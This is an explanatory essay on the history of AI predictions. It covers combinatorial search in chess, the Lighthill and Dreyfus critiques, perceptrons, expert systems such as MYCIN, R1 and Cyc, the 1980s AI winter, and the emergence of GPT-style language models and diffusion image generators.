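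A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. To look two moves ahead, one by each player, a program must examine 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions. To look four moves ahead, it must examine 1.5 million.

Programs can avoid much of this work with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move would let the opponent capture its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other 34 replies, because no other reply can make the move any better. The program still chooses a move as good as if it had checked everything. Pruning saves the most work when the program happens to examine the best moves first, and the figures in the right-hand column are for that case.

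| Moves ahead, counting each player's separately | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |

Now suppose that the computer becomes 1,000 times faster. Without pruning, it can look further ahead by

log(1,000) / log(35) ≈ 1.9

or about two moves by one player. With ideal pruning, each additional move multiplies the work by only about six (the square root of 35), so the program gains about four.

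Alex Bernstein's chess program of 1957 considered only seven plausible moves in each position. Looking four moves ahead, it reached 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions in about eight minutes. Forty years later, Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, roughly 40 million times as many. That increase lets a program look only about five moves further ahead without pruning, or ten with ideal pruning. Simon and Newell had hoped that rules of thumb would make that much computation unnecessary, but a program that skips 28 of 35 moves will sometimes miss the best one.

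Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, for an independent view of the field. His survey appeared with other scientists' replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He singled out the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. He found some respectable progress in automating practical tasks and in computer models of the nervous system, but very little in the general work on robots and problem-solving that was supposed to connect the two. Programs did well only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, and the best chess programs played at the level of English county club members.

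McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a way to reduce it. He thought Lighthill had overlooked AI's main purpose, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether or not the results had an immediate use. But he admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems, and that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions based on them before the schemes fell short of their hopes. He and Lighthill therefore disagreed more about the value of the research than about why the forecasts had failed.

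### Why a child's abilities were harder to program

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and others pointed out that things adults find hard, like chess and algebra, had been easier to program than things infants learn to do, like recognising a face or picking up a toy. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and that people use these abilities without knowing how they do it. Programmers therefore can't write down the rules for recognising a face as they can for algebra.

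By 1972 there was plenty of evidence for this. Lighthill reported that computers took a long time to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes, even against a clear background. Engineers were finding it extremely hard to match the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn.

The cause was easy to misjudge, however. Dreyfus complained that a robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took minutes to pick up a block. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, explained that his MIT colleagues had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and that they had since cut the time by a factor of ten. The same robot could catch a ball, which Papert said was possible because a ball is visually simple. This suggests that moving quickly was a smaller problem than making sense of an ordinary scene.

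### Too little computing power

Some researchers greatly underestimated how much computing power they would need. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky said he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but that it was still possible. The 704 performed about 12,000 calculations a second. Moravec estimated in 1988 that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion, or some 800 million times as many. Such estimates are very uncertain, but even if Moravec's was 1,000 times too high, the 704 was far too slow.

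Minsky also bet that a properly programmed 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce, in the same discussion, asked how long that would take and whether he would live to see it.

### Dreyfus and his critics

According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, to assess Newell and Simon's research after his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, put him in touch with the organization. Dreyfus argued that AI research repeatedly had early success and then met unexpected difficulty. He thought this happened because people do not think by working through explicit steps as the programs did.

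He described three human abilities that he believed the programs lacked. The first was the use of information at the edge of attention. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts to calculate. The second was the ability to see which features of a problem are essential. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its proofs by ignoring unimportant steps, but they had themselves sorted its 12 operations into eight essential and four inessential. The third was a tolerance for ambiguity. People can understand a sentence without first settling the exact meaning of every word.

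Dreyfus divided intelligence into four kinds of activity and, in effect, made a forecast for each. He had concluded that intelligence was not a single scale that programs could move up.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast for digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-for-word translation | Possible | Already achieved |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, checkers | Possible | Achieved |
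| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Possible only to a small extent | Programs beat top players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 |
| Informal activities | Translating a language, recognising distorted patterns | Impossible | Widely usable by the late 2010s |

For several decades Dreyfus's criticism was a much better guide to AI progress than the forecasts of Simon or Minsky. Translation and pattern recognition did hold the field back, as he had said they would. Muehlhauser finds that his criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also call his work very prescient, but think it could have improved AI research if it had been less antagonistic.

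Dreyfus overstated his case by claiming that the limits lay in digital computers themselves. He wrote that they appeared to be near the limit of what they could do, and that further significant progress would require an entirely different kind of machine. But the systems that now translate text and recognise images run on digital computers. Muehlhauser defends him by saying that when Dreyfus wrote "digital computer" he usually meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. On that reading much of his argument holds, but his forecast still fails, because a reader in 1965 would have concluded that these abilities had to wait for new kinds of hardware. He was closer to the truth when he observed that people learn informal skills from examples instead of rules, as today's systems do.

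Papert, a mathematician, wrote the most detailed reply to Dreyfus. He accused Dreyfus of relying on the earliest and simplest programs, most of them from a single 1963 anthology, and of assuming that if one method failed, every method would. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus answered that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had not made a prediction.

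Papert also found a numerical mistake in Dreyfus's claim that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as 20 moves ahead. With about seven legal moves in each position, a computer that examined a million positions a second would need some 2,500 years to do this.

Papert's strongest argument was that the way thinking feels to people does not determine how a machine must do the same job. Deep Blue later proved him right about chess. He also made a good case that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all possible computers from the tiny ones of the 1950s. Papert believed that an intelligent system would have to be very large, and that the main obstacle was a lack of money and skilled people. But he was just as dismissive of "romantic" researchers who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves. This now looks like his worst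 misjudgement, because neural networks, which usually start with random connection strengths, eventually solved the problems that the programs of the 1960s could not.

### Perceptrons and the neglected alternative

Some researchers were already working on such networks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two rival schools of early AI. One modeled intelligence on problem-solving and used logic, while the other modeled it on learning, used statistics and tried to simulate neurons.

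The best-known product of the second school was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights whenever it makes a mistake.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that simple networks of this kind have strict limits. The standard example is a perceptron with two inputs, each on or off, that should answer "yes" only when exactly one is on. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, then a and b must each be greater than t, because either input alone must produce a "yes". When both inputs are off, the total is zero and the answer must be "no", so t cannot be negative. But then a + b is also greater than t, so whatever the weights, the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs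 are on.

The proofs were correct but covered only networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves the problem above, but researchers did not yet have a widely known, efficient way to train one. Minsky and Papert also guessed, wrongly, that the extension to more layers would prove "sterile". Russell and Norvig, whose textbook Muehlhauser cites, write that the book soon caused funding for neural network research to shrink to almost nothing.

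### What people could have known at the time

Researchers could see the combinatorial explosion before they made their forecasts. In 1955 Newell wrote that the mechanisms he was proposing for chess were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. Researchers could not calculate in advance how well rules of thumb would control the explosion. They had to write programs to find out, and by the early 1960s the results were discouraging. In 1962 Newell acknowledged that most of the problems of organising such programs, including the General Problem Solver, were still at least partly unsolved.

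There were also early signs that perception would be difficult. Shannon said in 1961 that computers were good at long calculations but unusually bad at recognising patterns and at judgement. He suspected that these tasks would need a machine in which no single component had an easily described job, which fairly describes a neural network. Good's 1962 remark that the lizard would be harder than the baby Newton was another early sign.

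Other errors became clear only later. Nobody in 1965, including the sceptics, could have known how much computing power and how many examples a network would need to learn translation, or that training many layers would work at all.

Opinions differ on whether a sensible outsider should have believed the optimists. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference predicted a significant advance from one summer's work. Armstrong and colleagues argue that by all reasonable measures it should have been more reliable than the criticisms of an outsider like Dreyfus, but that it was less reliable. Muehlhauser guesses that he could have been swept up in the excitement after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he cannot put aside what he knows about the following 50 years. Still, the best warnings came from people who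 had looked at why particular programs failed, and anyone could check their reasons without comparing credentials.

### Was only the method wrong?

The 1960s forecasts were too early for different reasons in different tasks. A common defence of the early researchers is that they had a sound goal but the wrong method and inadequate hardware. This is partly true, since computers can now do most of the things that Dreyfus thought impossible for them.

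The chess programs of the 1960s mainly lacked speed, and Deep Blue later showed that their basic method was good enough. For translation, faster computers alone were not enough. Peter Toma, who left the Georgetown project in 1962, went on to develop SYSTRAN, which relied on hand-written rules. People used it for decades on faster and faster computers, but its output remained rough. A better method alone would not have been enough in 1965 either, because computers were far too slow to train a large network and very little text existed in digital form.

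The defence also does not apply to the dates that Simon, Minsky and Good gave, since a date depends on the method and the hardware as much as on the goal. They expected their existing methods, or modest improvements on them, to be enough, but most of what they predicted needed more than that.

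## What was expected of expert systems, and what did they deliver?

While others looked for general methods of problem-solving, a group at Stanford University wrote DENDRAL, a program that relied on detailed knowledge of one subject. Lederberg had designed a computer-controlled mass spectrometer to analyse the surface of Mars for signs of life. According to the National Library of Medicine, he soon applied the same principles in an ordinary chemical laboratory. This work led to DENDRAL, which he started in 1965 with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum.

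A mass spectrometer bombards a compound with electrons and measures the fragments. DENDRAL had to work out from the fragments how the atoms of the original molecule were joined. The number of possible structures grows rapidly with the number of atoms. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 molecules, while 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can form 366,319. DENDRAL could discard most of the candidates because chemists had told its programmers which structures produce which fragments.

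*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history from the same Stanford group, calls DENDRAL the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. Feigenbaum generalised this into what became known as the knowledge principle. It holds that a program's performance depends mainly on how much it knows about its subject, and much less on how it reasons.

If Feigenbaum was right, programmers could build expert-level systems one subject at a time, without first understanding intelligence in general. But somebody would have to supply the knowledge for each new subject.

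### How a rule-based system reasons

The Stanford group's next large project was MYCIN, which it began in the early 1970s. MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection, often before the laboratory had identified the organism responsible. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of about 500 rules. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives an example that reads roughly as follows:

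If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected all the rules that could conclude something about an organism's identity and checked their conditions. If it had no value for the organism's shape, it looked for other rules that could determine it, and if those failed it prompted the doctor to enter it. The doctor could respond to a question by typing "WHY", and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

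The 0.6 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Suppose that a second rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with a certainty factor of 0.4. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the formula for combining two positive factors X and Y:

X + Y(1 − X)

The combined value here is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The first rule raises the value 0.6 of the way to certainty, and the second raises it 0.4 of the remaining distance. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

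Certainty factors are rough measures of evidence, although they look like probabilities. The doctors who supplied the rules raised the numbers for especially dangerous organisms to make sure that MYCIN checked whether to treat them. The formula for combining the factors also assumes that each rule adds separate evidence. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.2 each combine to 0.89, even if all ten describe the same symptom in different words. This did little harm in MYCIN's field, where the program only had to produce a short list of likely organisms, but it could matter a lot in a field that required a single best answer.

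### Did MYCIN work?

The best evidence is a blinded test that Yu, Fagan and colleagues published in 1979 as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. Working from written summaries, MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, two doctors in training and a medical student each prescribed treatment. The researchers also included the treatment that each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions without knowing that one set came from a computer.

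| Prescriber | Share of ratings that were "acceptable" or better |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Best faculty specialist | 62.5% |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% |
| Medical student | 30% |

The test suggests that MYCIN was about as good as the Stanford specialists at this task. It does not show that MYCIN was better, because its lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism that turned out to be the cause. The test's main weakness is that it used only ten cases. MYCIN and the Stanford participants also worked from summaries written by someone else, so the test did not measure their ability to examine a patient or notice which facts matter.

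Doctors never used MYCIN on hospital wards, although this was the original plan. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that a consultation required the doctor to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of them about laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. The doctor could not volunteer an important fact and had to wait for MYCIN to ask for it. The program also needed an expensive type of computer that hospitals did not have. The MYCIN team had believed that the world would adopt a good enough program, and later called this belief naive.

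A prediction in 1970 that a computer would match specialists at choosing antibiotics within ten years would have been right, at least for meningitis, but hospitals were not using the computer for this by 1980.

### R1 and the commercial boom

The most famous commercial success was R1, later known as XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University wrote to check orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold computers as collections of parts, and its staff had to check that each order was complete and that the parts would fit together. By 1986 the program was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes.

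R1 avoided most of the obstacles that had stopped MYCIN. Digital owned the program, used it on orders the company had to process anyway, and could correct a mistake before it harmed anyone.

By 1988, according to the same account, Digital's AI group had 40 expert systems in use, and other companies had followed. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use. R1's savings were therefore very unusual. The AI industry, which also sold robots, vision systems and specialised computers, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

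### One program for many fields

MYCIN's designers had kept its medical rules separate from the program that reasoned with them. In 1974 William van Melle tested whether that program would work with a different set of rules. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, he used the service manual for a 1975 Pontiac to write 15 rules for finding faults in the car's horn. The rules worked with MYCIN's reasoning program, which the team then developed into EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN".

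Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes two systems built this way. SACON, with 170 rules, helped engineers choose how to simulate the stresses on a structure such as an aircraft wing. CLOT, with 63 rules, diagnosed bleeding disorders. Its rules came from a third-year medical student, and no specialist had yet refined them.

EMYCIN was general in the sense that the same program could reason about both wings and blood. But it suited only one kind of problem, in which the user describes a fixed set of facts and the program weighs the evidence for each answer on a prepared list. It could not easily make plans or follow a changing situation. Even MYCIN had needed specially written procedures to choose a combination of drugs.

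The knowledge in one EMYCIN system also did not carry over to another. SACON's 170 rules, for example, were of no use in CLOT. If Feigenbaum was right that an expert system's power lies in its knowledge, then EMYCIN let people reuse the less important part of the system, and they had to build the knowledge again for each field.

### What the promoters forecast

Most promoters of expert systems in the early 1980s expected many useful programs for narrow jobs. A 1984 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering. It reported that some proponents imagined a diagnostic system that would pool the knowledge of many specialists and outperform any doctor. But the article described such advances as many years away, and predicted that systems better than human experts would be "very specialized and very few".

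Some insiders were cautious as well. Buchanan, in *Expert Systems*, a paper on their use in space, wrote that NASA's space station offered numerous opportunities but that many of them would first require substantial research. (Bruce Buchanan had worked on both DENDRAL and MYCIN.)

Japan's government was more ambitious. In 1981 it announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The machines were to reason with logic, using many processors at once, and to draw on large stores of knowledge. People were supposed to be able to talk to them in ordinary language. One goal was a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy.

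The project started in 1982 and cost roughly $400 million over the decade. By 1992 its researchers had built several parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but nothing that could hold an ordinary conversation or translate at the planned level. The hardware was also in little demand, because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. The project trained many researchers and gave its software away free, but it failed to achieve its stated aims.

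In response to the announcement, American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), to keep up with Japan, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. These decisions made the boom bigger and showed how seriously governments and companies took the Japanese forecast, but they were not evidence that it was correct.

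### Why the approach did not broaden

An expert system could handle only the cases its rules covered, and those rules took a lot of work to obtain. Specialists often could not say how they reached a decision, so a "knowledge engineer" had to interview them, write rules, try the rules on cases and take the mistakes back to the specialists. Bennett and Engelmore call this a "well-known and crucial bottleneck".

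The MYCIN team looked for easier ways to build a set of rules. It hoped that specialists could enter rules themselves, but found that the more complex the field was, the less time they seemed able to spare. It considered having a program read medical journals, but preparing an article for the program took about as much thought as writing the rules by hand. When specialists thought about a problem differently, the best solution the team found was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

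Expert systems could also fail badly just outside the area their rules covered. McCarthy once told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a baby in the womb, and MYCIN accepted this. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently no rule that applied this fact to the source of a sample. Expert systems lacked the common sense that human specialists still have at the edge of their expertise, so they could give an absurd answer in the same format as a good one.

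The rules also became harder to maintain as their number grew, because they interacted. Each rule was in principle a separate piece of knowledge, and van Melle wrote that one could add or delete rules without drastically affecting the system as a whole. But someone writing a new rule sometimes needed to know what was in the others. For example, MYCIN ignored any conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 or less. Two rules that each gave the same organism a certainty of 0.1 combined to 0.19, so MYCIN ignored that organism, but a third such rule would raise the certainty above 0.2.

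Worse, an early version of the formula could make MYCIN drop a diagnosis that nearly all the evidence favoured. Eight or nine rules might together support a diagnosis at 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce this to 0.199. The team corrected the formula in about 1977.

R1 was much larger than MYCIN. By 1987 it had more than 6,000 rules, and Digital's staff had to change about half of the rules every year because the company kept changing its products. R1 was valuable enough to justify this expense, but a system that saved $100,000 a year could not pay for many full-time programmers.

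Finally, expert systems of this kind did not learn. MYCIN would treat its thousandth patient with the same rules as its first unless somebody edited them. The MYCIN team lacked the resources to try deriving rules from cases automatically, and expected it to be difficult. When a chain of several rules led to a bad conclusion, it took a specialist to work out which one was at fault. (Systems that learn from data instead of rules avoid much of this work.)

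These problems were worse in combination. A company could make a system less brittle by adding rules, but then it had to pay specialists for more interviews and programmers for more upkeep.

### Cyc and common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people share, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project at MCC to write this knowledge down by hand, so that a program could fall back on common sense when its specialised rules didn't cover a case.

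Lenat planned to build Cyc in about ten years. In 1986 he estimated that it would require 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading, so people would no longer have to enter everything.

By 2017 Cyc contained about 25 million rules and other statements and had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work. That is about 100 times as many entries and three times as much work as Lenat had estimated in 1986, although the comparison is rough because he may have been counting larger rules. Companies and government agencies have used Cyc for particular tasks, but it never learned mostly by reading or gave other programs general common sense.

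Lenat's forecast was unusually easy to check because it included a date and an estimate of the effort. He was right that the lack of common sense was a central problem. But nobody knew how much common sense there was to write down, so his estimate of the work was little more than a guess.

### The 1984 warning of an "AI winter"

Some AI researchers thought early on that the boom would end badly. In 1984, a panel at the field's main American conference in Austin, Texas, discussed whether expectations had become too high. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript in *The Dark Ages of AI*.

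The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the John McDermott who wrote R1), described a worst case five years ahead that some people were already calling an "AI winter". He did not think this, or even a milder version, was likely. The outcomes in the table come partly from a chronology in *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article.

| Drew McDermott's worst case for about 1989 | What happened |
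|---|---|
| The US military's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its driverless vehicles fail | Test vehicles drove slowly on roads, but the initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988 |
| The Fifth Generation gets nowhere and Japan's government abandons computing | The project ran until 1992 and missed its main aims; the government kept funding computer research |
| Every start-up fails and large companies lose interest | The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987; many start-ups failed, but not all |
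| Funding for AI disappears and researchers rename their projects | Funding fell but did not disappear; some people avoided the term "AI" |

The milder version therefore did happen. Drew McDermott had identified the danger well but underestimated its probability.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, gave the most specific reason for worry. Large companies were setting up AI groups so fast that they had to staff them with people who had little training in AI. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, who would then complain to the senior Defense Department officials who influenced research funding. He also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems and believed that they could already capture everything a person knows. Schank had to explain that nobody knew how to do that.

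Ron Ohlander, who represented the Defense Department's research agency, correctly expected some of the new companies to fail. He also expected government funding to continue and probably increase, but was proved wrong within four years.

John McDermott was more optimistic. When an audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems besides R1, adding "I don't see any", McDermott named several, but he did not know how much money they saved or how regularly people used them. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years. By 1988, Digital had 40 systems and DuPont had 100, so he was clearly right. He also predicted that disappointed customers would simply become better informed and keep supporting the field, which proved less accurate. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that researchers were still worried about an AI winter in 1993–95.

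### Did the forecasts fail, or only the publicity?

The prediction that companies would find many profitable uses for narrow expert systems largely came true within a few years. The people who made it had already seen programs like MYCIN and R1 do similar work, so they did not have to assume a major discovery. But they underestimated the cost of building and maintaining such systems.

Specialists share the blame for the rest with journalists and salespeople. The Fifth Generation project and Cyc were serious plans by specialists, with budgets and deadlines, and both missed their main goals. Like the forecasters of the 1960s, their planners assumed that a method that worked on small, well-chosen problems would keep working on much larger ones. They were probably less excusable than Simon and Newell, because by the early 1980s anyone could read about how that assumption had failed.

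The publicity also made the later disappointment look larger than it was. Rule-based programs survived the end of the boom. Banks still use hand-written rules to check transactions, and hospitals use them to warn about dangerous combinations of drugs, but hardly anyone calls these programs AI. The change of name had started before the collapse. At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said that his group of four was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI". He said that his company was not going to "try for a home run and strike out swinging", and that he expected modest improvements from the technology.

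## How did generative models arise, and did anyone foresee them?

Unlike an expert system, a language model acquires most of its knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text, so nobody has to write rules or decide in advance which subjects it should cover.

### How predicting the next word teaches other skills

Training starts with a very large collection of text and a neural network whose connection strengths are random. The network receives the beginning of a passage and produces a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The training program then looks up the word that actually follows and calculates a penalty:

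penalty = −log₂(p)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct word. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 point, and a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. The program adjusts every connection strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this for billions of words.

At first the network mostly learns which words are common. After that, it can reduce the penalty only by learning whatever else determines the next word, and that varies from sentence to sentence.

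In "The keys to the old cabinet ___ on the table", a network that went by the nearest noun would favour "is". To favour "are", it has to use grammar to connect the verb with "keys". Any city would be grammatical in "The capital of Australia is ___", so choosing Canberra requires factual knowledge. Completing "Maria had 48 stamps and bought 76 more, so now she has ___" with 124 requires arithmetic.

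A network could memorise that one sum, but there are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000, and most rarely appear in print. A procedure for adding works for every pair, so a network of limited size can reduce its penalty further by learning something like the procedure.

Whole tasks can be learned in the same way. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues found many translations in ordinary web pages. One writer, for example, gives a saying in French and then repeats it in English in brackets. To predict the words in brackets, a network has to translate, although nobody labelled the page as a translation exercise. A user can then get a translation by typing the start of a similar passage and letting the model continue it.

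Radford and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI also gave a more formal argument. A translation test scores only the words of the answer, while language-model training scores every word, including the words of the answer. A perfect predictor of text would therefore be perfect at every task the text contains. But real networks are far from perfect, and the argument does not establish how good a predictor must become before a particular skill appears. A network can also reduce its prediction error with shortcuts. For example, the OpenAI team found that its model often answered a "who" question with some name from the document.

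### From Shannon's guessing game to the transformer

The idea of generating text by prediction is older than AI. In 1948 Claude Shannon produced sentences by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous one in English. One result began "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Each pair of adjacent words is plausible, but the text as a whole has no meaning.

In 1951 Shannon measured how well people predict text. He had someone guess a passage one character at a time, and gave the right answer after each mistake. The first guess was correct for 89 of 129 characters. Shannon estimated that a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters has only about 0.6 to 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Bits are the unit of the penalty above. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the uncertainty would be 4.75 bits.

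For decades engineers built on Shannon's first method by counting longer sequences of words, mainly for speech recognition. But most sequences of five or six words never occur even in an enormous collection of text, so there is nothing to count. Neural networks can handle such sequences by learning that similar words behave in similar ways. The early ones read a text word by word and kept a running summary, which tended to lose details from much earlier in the text.

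In 2017 a team mostly at Google published the transformer, a network design intended for machine translation. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant the other words are and draws information directly from those that are. In the sentence about the cabinet, it can link the missing verb straight to "keys". It can also process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips and made much larger networks practical.

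### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do without special training

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, is a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable connection strengths. It was trained on text from about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. GPT-3 followed in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes it as having nearly the same design but 175 billion parameters and much more training text.

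Until then, researchers usually trained a model further for each task, using thousands of labeled examples. OpenAI's researchers instead typed in an instruction or the start of a passage, sometimes with a few worked examples, and left the model's connection strengths unchanged.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 63% | 76% | 86% |
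| Answering questions about a text (people score 89) | 55 | 82 | 85 |
| Answering factual questions from Google searches | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Translating French into English (overlap with human translations, out of 100) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |

GPT-2 had worked examples for the factual questions and the translations, so the last column is the fairer comparison in those two rows.

GPT-2 answered questions about a text as well as or better than three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 labeled examples. But its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three random sentences from each article. Radford and colleagues concluded that its performance was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

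GPT-3's most striking results were in arithmetic. When given examples, it got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only half of the two-digit sums right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. It also made mistakes like failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

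The team also asked about 80 Americans to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones. The participants were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. In other tests, GPT-3 could not reverse the letters of a word or tell whether two sentences used a word in the same sense, and it had trouble with questions like whether cheese melts in a fridge.

GPT-3's training text included some test questions because a bug interfered with the team's attempt to remove them. The researchers found that this made little difference to most scores, and they marked the results they doubted.

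### What the researchers had expected

Radford and colleagues based GPT-2 on what they called "our speculation" that a large enough model would begin to perform the tasks it saw in its training text, because doing so would help it predict that text. They were right in general, but they had not expected GPT-2 to translate French, because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages. The French that remained was about one five-hundredth of what researchers normally used for translation.

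The GPT-3 team had more evidence to work from. Earlier work had shown that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, and the team reasoned that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt might improve too. But shortly before GPT-3 appeared, Yonatan Bisk and other language researchers pointed out that doubling a model's size had recently raised scores on the last-word test by only 1.5 percentage points, and argued that making everything far bigger was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous best score on that test by 8 percentage points without examples and 18 with them.

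Many specialists were surprised. The AI Index (2021), an annual review of the field, called GPT-3's ability to do tasks it had not been trained for "surprising" and said that GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability.

Brown and colleagues thought that making models larger would probably reach its limits eventually if the models were trained only to predict text. They suggested adding images and training models on human judgements. OpenAI and other companies soon did both.

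### Image generators and ChatGPT

Most image generators learn to remove noise. During training, a program takes a picture with a caption and mixes it with random static:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × static

When a is close to 1 the picture is almost clean, and when a is 0 only static remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the value of a, and estimates the static. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its estimate and the static actually added. If the caption is "a dog in the snow" and the picture is very noisy, the network can estimate the static well only if it has learned what dogs and snow look like.

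To make a new picture, the program starts with static and a caption. The network estimates the static in the image, the program removes a little of it, and the process repeats until a picture emerges. In 2022, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion brought this method to the public.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company built it by further training a successor of GPT-3 on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of the model's answers. Much of the underlying ability already existed, but ChatGPT let anyone use it by asking a question in plain words.

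### Moravec and the price of computing power

A forecast of generative models could be right about when they would arrive, how they would work or what they could do. Hans Moravec is the best-known forecaster who may have got the date right. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would match people by 2028.

He based this on the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

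1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec then scaled this up to the whole brain. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second. He extrapolated the historical fall in the cost of computing and projected that a $10,000 computer would reach this speed by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he scaled by volume instead, which gave 100 trillion. He still expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030, because prices were falling faster than before.

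Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Grace (2015) found that computing prices were roughly what he had projected in a 1997 graph. A graphics card that cost about $1,200 passed 10 trillion calculations a second in 2016, and one that cost about $2,000 passed 100 trillion in 2025. These chips do simple arithmetic in bulk, so comparing them with a general-purpose computer overstates their performance.

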